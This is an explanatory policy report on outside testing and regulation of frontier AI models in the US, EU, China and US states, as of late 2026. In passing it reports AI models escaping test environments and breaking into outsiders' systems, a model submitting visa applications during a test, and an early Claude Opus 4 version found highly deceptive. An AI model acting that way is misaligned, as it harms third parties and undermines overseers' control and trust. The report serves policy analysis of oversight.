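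According to R&D World, the model flagged more than 10,000 serious or critical flaws for the partners. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in the two most serious categories. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

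Testers can calculate what share of hacking puzzles a model solves, but Mozilla's 271 flaws don't show what share the model missed, because nobody knows how many Firefox contains. The flaws were in software that people use, though, so it is hard to dismiss the model's ability as something that appears only in artificial tests. Anthropic and its partners supplied the figures and had reasons to present the programme as a success, but Mozilla's figure counts flaws it fixed, which is harder to inflate than a count of flaws a model has flagged.

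Glasswing was much less useful as a test of safeguards. Its partners wanted a model that was good at finding flaws and had little reason to try to trick it into helping a criminal or to check whether it would sabotage its developer's research. A staged release like this complements specialist testing but can't replace it.

The US government soon took an interest in who could join. The White House had opposed Anthropic's plan that spring to add 70 organisations, but on 2 June the company said it had added another 150, Fortune (2026) reported. The same day, Trump signed the executive order, which included a provision for trusted partners. By the end of June officials were approving the users of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, so a practice that a company had started on its own initiative was continuing under government pressure.

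### How to tell who asked for a test

A system card may describe a government test, a paid security review and an early customer's comments in the same section, often under a heading such as "external testing". A few details can help readers tell them apart.

The tester's identity is a good start. If it is a private firm and the card mentions no official request, the company probably arranged the test. If it is CAISI or AISI, a government took part, but readers can't tell from the name alone who proposed the test or whether standing terms governed it. A reference to an agreement usually means formal testing. A phrase such as "at the request of" suggests a single request, while "we engaged" or "we commissioned" suggests that the company arranged the test. "We provided early access to" is the least helpful wording because it fits all of these cases.

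OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is a good one to practise on, because METR's separate report covers some of the same ground.

| Tester | What OpenAI disclosed in the card | Most likely label | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Early access under a newly signed agreement that covered tests before and after release | Formal, voluntary | The agreement's other terms and the length of the test |
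| UK AISI | Early access, with no agreement named | Voluntary, but either formal or ad hoc | Who proposed the test and what terms applied |
| METR | An outside assessment of risks from the model acting on its own | Company-initiated, voluntary | OpenAI's power to approve METR's report, which METR disclosed itself |
| Apollo Research | An outside test for deception | Company-initiated, voluntary | Whether OpenAI paid, and who decided what to publish |
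| Microsoft's red team | Attacks on the model by Microsoft staff | Company-initiated, voluntary | How free the team was to criticise a close business partner |

The card's wording about CAISI suggests that OpenAI had signed a new version of its agreement by August 2025, although NIST didn't announce until May 2026 that CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements. The wording about AISI is much vaguer, even though both institutes tested the same model for similar risks. Microsoft, which also has an entry in the card, was an external tester but not an independent one, since it was one of OpenAI's largest investors and sold OpenAI's models to its own customers.

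Readers can also learn little from a card about tests that never happened. It was the *Financial Times*, for example, that drew attention to the missing AISI test of Mythos 5.1. Comparing a new card with the previous one can reveal testers who are no longer listed, though there may be an innocent explanation.

### The September accord

In autumn 2026 the US government made outside checks part of its own policy. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

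The companies committed to four layers of checks, which *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes in detail. On 3 December, at a meeting with the government's AI task force, they agreed to dates for carrying out the checks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines.

| Commitment in the accord | Deadline agreed in December |
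|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls | Hire one by 31 December, with no date for finishing the work |
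| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this | Aim to meet and review compliance by 31 January |

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into other people's systems, which had become an urgent problem. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) noted that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered outsiders' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

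Auditing a company's controls differs from testing its models. Suppose a company's rules require it to run 40 hacking challenges before every launch and to delay any model that solves more than 30. An auditor could confirm that staff ran all 40, recorded the scores honestly and followed the rule. The company would pass the audit even if the challenges were far too easy. An evaluator who attacked the model directly would be more likely to notice this weakness. The accord allows a company to use an "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls work as intended. It doesn't require a new outside test of each model before release.

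Companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may start work before they have much to audit against. The auditors could help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino pointed out. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a Semafor report that called the accord "nonbinding", and the December dates don't make it binding. A company's contract with its auditor would be enforceable, but the company negotiates that contract and can choose another auditor when it ends. The accord also gives no government agency access to an unreleased model or a say over its launch.

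The accord may still change what companies do, because the signatories made specific promises in public and journalists can easily check in January whether each company has named an auditor. People close to the accord disagreed about how much it achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", Basu wrote, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

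### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counting from the meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". That last subject could include outside testing. However, the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules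 at the meeting, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The task force was firmer about incidents. That week its leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". Its first case concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is to build a reporting system that would give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

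None of the reports mentions a law that requires companies to use this system or a penalty for reporting late. The demand is best described as informal pressure, though quite strong, since it came from an intelligence chief and a senior Pentagon official. It concerns things that have already gone wrong, so a company could report every incident on the day it happened and never let an official test an unreleased model.

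Incident reports could still lead to tests. If a developer reported that a model had escaped from a test environment, CAISI or the NSA would have an obvious reason to ask for access to it, and the developer would find it awkward to refuse. No such procedure appears in the accounts of the charter, but it would be a natural use of the system.

### A regulator run by the industry

The accord also encourages companies to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, thought many people had overlooked this. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Nguyen predicted that Clayton would give the companies implicit approval to set up a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules for its own members.

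The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that supervises FINRA. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July 2026. The body would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and highly paid experts.

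Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering something similar that month, an independent watchdog that would vet models with the industry's help. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead without it. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. *The Information* then reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the body's enforcement powers were still unknown.

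Those powers are the most important part of the plan. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion is serious because federal law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to be members. The Securities and Exchange Commission also approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI body without government backing would have no such legal support. Its members could agree by contract to fines, but a developer that disliked the rules could leave, or never join, and still release its models. The body doesn't exist yet, so the plan currently binds no one.

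Supporters argue that an industry body would be less political than a government agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled by the White House. Concern about political control is reasonable, because officials published no criteria when they decided which customers could have Mythos and GPT-5.6. An industry body could also pay for testers that CAISI can't afford on its small budget.

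Smaller competitors have more reason to worry. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Three rivals that agree on what counts as an adequate test could easily choose one that a smaller company can't afford. They might do so without bad intent, simply by writing down what they already do.

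Nguyen thinks that self-regulation can work but that nobody will trust six companies to define safety by themselves. FINRA is harder for a few firms to control because it has thousands of members and its board includes public-interest directors. Nguyen would therefore open the AI body to hospitals, banks and other users of AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups, and let allies such as AISI comment. Others doubt that any such design would be enough. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us ...*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulators can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, similarly wants a way to ensure that the labs' decisions serve the public.

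The comparison with FINRA supports the critics. FINRA is evidence that self-regulation can work under a law and a supervising agency, and the AI companies' current plan has neither.

### Whether outside testers can be independent

The usual objection to outside testing is that the testers need the developers more than the developers need them. A security firm that embarrasses its client may lose the next contract. Refusing payment, as METR does, solves only part of the problem, because METR still needs access to new models and a developer can stop inviting it. Even an honest tester might describe a worrying result a little more gently, or agree not to pursue a question that the developer finds annoying.

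There is some good evidence that outside testers can be critical of the companies they work with. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and said it had since fixed much of the problem. Apollo kept testing Anthropic's models, so harsh findings don't always end a relationship. Testers also have reputations to protect, since approval from a firm that approves everything is worth little to a developer.

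But Anthropic chose to publish that advice. Outsiders mostly see the cases in which the developer allowed publication, and they wouldn't know if another company had kept a similar warning secret. So the example shows that a tester can be frank with a developer and that one developer tolerated it, but not how often this happens.

Better terms for outside testers would help. A developer could promise in advance that the tester may publish its conclusions whatever they are, with cuts only for security reasons. It could also commit to using the same tester for several models, so that the tester wouldn't lose the work over one bad report. A common fund could pay testers, so that a developer's money wouldn't be tied to its choice of tester. The planned standards body might run such a fund, though the same few companies would be paying for it.

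Federally funded research centres could also serve as assessors, as Mingyan Liu proposed in the paper for the Federation of American Scientists. Besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the candidates include the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, which keeps them from depending on AI companies' fees. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, which should keep the extra cost manageable, though Liu accepts that another assessor would lengthen the process. Nguyen suggests that such a centre or a national laboratory could help the industry body decide what to measure.

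Because the centres depend on the Pentagon, a non-profit like METR might be freer to judge whether a model is too dangerous for military use. Using both kinds of tester would make sense. But neither could examine an unreleased model without the developer's consent unless a law required the developer to provide the model.

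## Laws that already impose testing or access duties

The European Union and China no longer rely entirely on developers to agree to outside examination of their AI models. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to test them, and it lets officials demand access and fine a company that refuses. China requires a security assessment and a filing before a company launches a chatbot or similar service to the public. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models that require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but neither state tests the models.

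### The European duty to test

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, including American ones. Its strictest rules for models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold and can add other models based on factors such as their measured abilities or number of users.

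*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacking it to find weaknesses, and keep a record of the work. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks.

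Developers do this testing themselves. Article 55 sets no pass mark and doesn't make them wait for an official to check the results. It is still stricter than Biden's reporting rule, under which a company that had run no tests had nothing to report. A European developer breaks the law if it runs no tests or if its tests fall well short of the state of the art, although the Commission would have to detect the violation before it could act.

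The Act can't do much about a model that its developer keeps out of Europe. For example, Article 55 probably didn't apply to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic offered it only to American organisations.

### A voluntary code tied to a legal duty

Article 55 is short, so the Commission had independent experts draft a more detailed code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 55. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, are still bound by the same four duties and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

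Signing the code has another advantage, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The code is more specific than the Act about outside testing. Signatories agree to give the Commission a report on each model's risks, normally by launch. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Because the company chooses the evaluator, this testing has some of the weaknesses of the private tests developers already arrange. But a signatory that skips the outside test without a good reason will find it harder to argue that it met its legal duty.

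### What European officials can demand

The European Commission can also test a model itself, on two grounds set out in the current text of *Article 92*. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, may evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must first consult a board of national representatives, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations.

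The procedural rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), show how much access it can demand:

- the model's weights and source code, and the infrastructure that hosts it
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have
- freedom from technical limits that would materially hinder the evaluation
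- where necessary, an end to any logging that would let the developer watch the tests.

AISI and CAISI have no right to any of this. For example, the Commission could have demanded GPT-5's full reasoning, which AISI did not have.

The rules are also stricter about who does the testing. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or other developers over at least the previous 12 months. A security firm that sells its services to AI companies may have trouble qualifying, although such contracts don't automatically disqualify it. The developer can object to the expert, but the Commission makes the choice.

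A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same limit applies to breaches of Article 55 and to misleading answers. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* called these powers "among the most far-reaching" that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

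The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Refusing access would itself be a breach, so a developer that denied officials access to a model they had good reason to think dangerous could conceivably be fined and blocked from launching it in Europe.

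It is less clear whether the Commission can insist on a test before launch. Developers must notify it when they know they are building a model with systemic risk, so it should hear about the model early. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that Article 92 doesn't apply until launch. The Commission could reply that its power to block a model would be of little use if it couldn't examine the model first. Nobody seems to have tested either argument in court.

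### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone some rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in recruitment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change Articles 55, 92 and 101, but it rewrote a paragraph about codes of practice. Under the original, the Commission could have formally approved a code and given it "general validity" across the EU. Now the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment.

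The amendments also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, the products built on models. If the same company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can order access to the product, inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties for resisting. The legal text limits these powers to systems, although an independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes them as powers over developers of general-purpose models. The powers might still give officials a second way to examine a model once it is inside a product.

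One new provision does require testing and approval before launch, but only for certain high-risk systems that already need an outside assessment. The AI Office is responsible for checking these systems and must delegate the work to approved testing bodies. The provision will probably affect mostly biometric products, such as facial recognition, and the high-risk rules for those don't apply until December 2027. A new frontier model doesn't need this approval just because it is powerful.

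### The first months of enforcement

The Article 55 duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on model testing and other subjects. The Commission still prefers to hold technical discussions with developers first, and regards its formal powers as a backup.

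The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then.

The most important cases so far concern the accidents of summer 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated them as the first test of how far the Act reaches. The AI Office sent both companies formal requests because it found the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions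 OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.

The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It therefore doesn't seem to have used its power to demand access to either company's models, and no fine has been reported. If it finds the replies inadequate, evaluating the models under Article 92 would be a natural next step.

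The companies have a serious defence, because the accidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's case is probably stronger if the model was already on the European market, or went on sale there later, than if it was never released. A broad research exemption would leave the Commission with much less power over models in the weeks before release, when developers can most easily fix them.

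### China's assessment before launch

China's rules come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice includes most chatbots open to the public. Before launch, the provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures don't cover companies that use generative AI only internally or sell it only abroad.

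The provider runs the initial tests, or hires someone to run them. A technical standard from 2024 describes what regulators expect. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible, since a model that refused everything would otherwise pass.

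Officials then run their own tests. The provider sends its results, its question bank and a test account to the local CAC office, which tests the model with questions and passes the application to the national office. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials put batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said officials tested its model in a conference room at its office. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation, and the process took months.

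This is formally a filing rather than a licence, but in practice a company waits for the CAC to accept the filing before it opens the service to the public, and the CAC can ask for changes first. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can warn it, order it to fix the problem or suspend the service. Other laws on cybersecurity and data allow fines.

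China's system is the most compulsory of those described here, but it is a poor template for anyone worried about hacking or biological weapons. Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and false information. A 90% pass mark might be tolerable for occasional embarrassing answers, but it would be far too low for a model that gave usable instructions for making a pathogen in one answer out of ten. The system also applies to services, so it offers less control over open weights that people abroad download and run themselves. Z.ai and Moonshot AI both run public chatbots in China and have presumably been through the process, yet CAISI still had to test their models' hacking ability itself.

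### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

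SB 53 therefore requires testing mainly to the extent that a company has promised it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the two sides disagreed about how to interpret the framework. A company can reduce the risk of such disputes by promising less, but it would have to do so publicly.

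Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The requirement is unusual and valuable, but it doesn't give the state a right to examine the models.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It includes loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A model that broke into another company's network during a test without hurting or deceiving anyone would probably not qualify. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the Act.

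New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have come closer to blocking releases than anything else in either state's law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law but will not test or approve models.

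The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. An attempt to add similar language to a defence bill failed later that year. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

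An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump still needs Congress or the courts to override one. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard that would replace many state rules. Congress doesn't appear to have passed one, and no court seems to have blocked SB 53. A company could challenge SB 53 by arguing that the state is forcing it to speak, since most of the law's duties are duties to publish. The law already lets California accept incident reports made under federal rules that are at least as strict as its own.

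### Four duties that are easy to confuse

"Mandatory testing" can refer to any of four legal duties, and a law may impose one without the others. Take Larch, the hypothetical company that plans to release a model on 1 March:

- **A duty to test** means that Larch must run hacking tasks on the model, or hire someone to run them.
- **A duty to report results** means that Larch must publish what it found or send it to officials.
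- **A duty to give access** means that Larch must let government engineers, or experts they appoint, examine the model.
- **A duty to wait for approval** means that Larch can't release the model until an official agrees, even if it has done everything else.

| Law | Test | Report results | Give the government access | Wait for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Yes, by the developer | Yes, through records, incident reports and answers to requests | Yes, if the Commission demands it | No, but the Commission can block a model in some cases |
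| China's 2023 measures, for public services | Yes, by the provider | Yes, in the filing | Yes, before launch | Yes, in practice |
| California's SB 53 | Only as the developer's own framework promises | Yes, to the public and partly to the state | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Only as the developer's own framework promises | Yes, to the public and partly to the state | No | No |

A duty to report results costs a government the least, because it requires no laboratory and few experts, but officials learn only what the company measured. A duty to give access solves this if the government has people who can use the access well. Staffing is a concern in the EU, and the 2026 amendments call for the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

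Requiring developers to wait for officials before release gives those officials the most power, but it also makes their delays the most expensive for developers. If the CAC takes three months over a filing, the company can't sell its service to the public during that time, whereas a developer can usually keep selling a model that is already on the market while the Commission evaluates it.

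## Proposals to make testing compulsory

US federal law does not yet require frontier developers to test their models, report the results, give officials access or wait for approval. In summer 2026 a senator, two AI companies and an advocacy group each published a plan that would impose at least one of these duties. The plans differ most on whether anyone could stop a release after a bad result. The British government is also discussing rules, but it wants an international agreement first.

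### Senator Warner's bill

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. Some parts of Section 3, "Enabling testing", are optional. For example, the NSA would run a secure test-bed where companies that operate critical infrastructure could check how an unreleased model might affect their systems.

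But section 3(c) requires developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Section 3 doesn't require the NSA to test the model, and it gives no official the power to approve or block a release. The NSA would send the developer "voluntary security guidance", which the developer could ignore.

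A developer that breaks the rule faces a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The Attorney General must first give it seven days to comply, which means withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. The bill sets no maximum fine, but the minimum comes to $36.5 million a year. If courts stayed near that minimum, a rich developer might decide to pay rather than comply. Under the EU's AI Act, by comparison, a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion for refusing access.

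Under the penalty clause, the fine runs for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance". A developer that gave access late could therefore owe more each day until the NSA sent its guidance, however long that took. The guidance would then work rather like an approval for a company that had already broken the rule, though Warner may not have intended this.

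The bill's definition of a frontier model is very broad. It covers any model that shows "high levels of performance" at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could modify to do so. The definition has no computing threshold, so a literal reading might include many small models. A new board at NIST would work out which abilities count. Its members would come from several agencies, including the NSA, and from outside government, including AI developers.

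### Plans from OpenAI and Anthropic

In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI proposed making testing by CAISI compulsory. The company published the blueprint in the same week that Trump signed his June executive order. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, went through the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, Congress would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for example because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

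Khan argues that this makes the "mandatory" duty closer to advisory, and that it would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan would prefer a missed deadline to trigger a limited extension. The criticism of the deadline is convincing, but the plan would still change a lot. CAISI has published very little about unreleased American models, and the plan would require a developer to explain publicly why it had ignored a warning. That might deter a company that cares about its reputation, though publishing the warning would not undo the harm if the model caused a catastrophe.

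The blueprint also fits what OpenAI did later that month, when it accepted a restricted release of GPT-5.6 but objected to permanent government vetting. A test with a deadline and no veto would have protected the company from that kind of delay.

Anthropic proposed a stricter framework on 10 June. In an accompanying essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that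 fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

The framework (Anthropic, 2026) mentions licensing the evaluators. Licensing would give the government some control over private testers, since it could presumably revoke the licence of a firm that was too lenient with its clients. Passing the tests would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

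Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department sent a letter restricting Anthropic's newest models. The restriction gave the company an obvious commercial reason to prefer a law with clear procedures, but it had asked for one before it knew about the letter.

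### Government examiners and emergency orders

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, set out a plan for compulsory testing in its August 2026 framework, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The framework it published in October 2026 is mainly about disclosure. It would make companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

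That plan covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It applies to models a company uses internally as well as those it sells. The government would set minimum safety standards, and its examiners would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. A company that promised to run only easy tests, and did so, would pass the first check but fail the second. California's and New York's laws don't include the second check.

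Senior officials could also order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a dangerous model. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm". If this rule had applied to the June order against Anthropic, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June to keep it in force. The actual restrictions lasted 18 days, and no judge ruled on them.

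A less prominent clause may give officials more power. Under it, the developer should halt further development or deployment during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. ARI gives no time limit for this halt. Officials who wanted to delay a model might find it easier to question a safeguard than to prove an emergency to a judge.

| Plan | Who would test | Could the government stop a release? | Penalty for refusing |
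|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | The NSA, if it chose to | No | At least $100,000 a day |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | No | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts |
| Anthropic's framework | Qualified third parties | Yes | Fines based on worldwide revenue |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's August plan | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited firms | Yes, with court review of emergency orders | Penalties set by statute, with no amounts |

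### The prospects in Congress

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles on 7 October under which NIST would set standards, and the government and third parties would test models continuously. An aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test whether a model can help with weapons, while outside testers might check whether it deceives its operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). There was no bill text, and the penalties were undecided.

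Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been working on an AI safety bill. Negotiators wanted it to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Other bills would require less. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes one that would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules. A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give CAISI $100 million a year and adopt transparency rules like California's, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

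The main obstacle is disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws, as the Thune–Klobuchar draft would. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is useful only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Many Democrats refuse to give up state laws for a weaker federal one. Khan warns that Congress can cancel a state law in a day, but CAISI would need years to build the tests meant to replace it. A federal law could avoid this gap by leaving state rules in force until CAISI was ready.

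In October, Hashim and Irwin (*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026) expected none of these bills to pass that year. State politics also suggests that the milder plans have better chances. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones based on what companies already did had become law. But its analysis ends in June 2026, before that summer's accidents with AI agents. By December, a technology governance expert quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) saw support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing.

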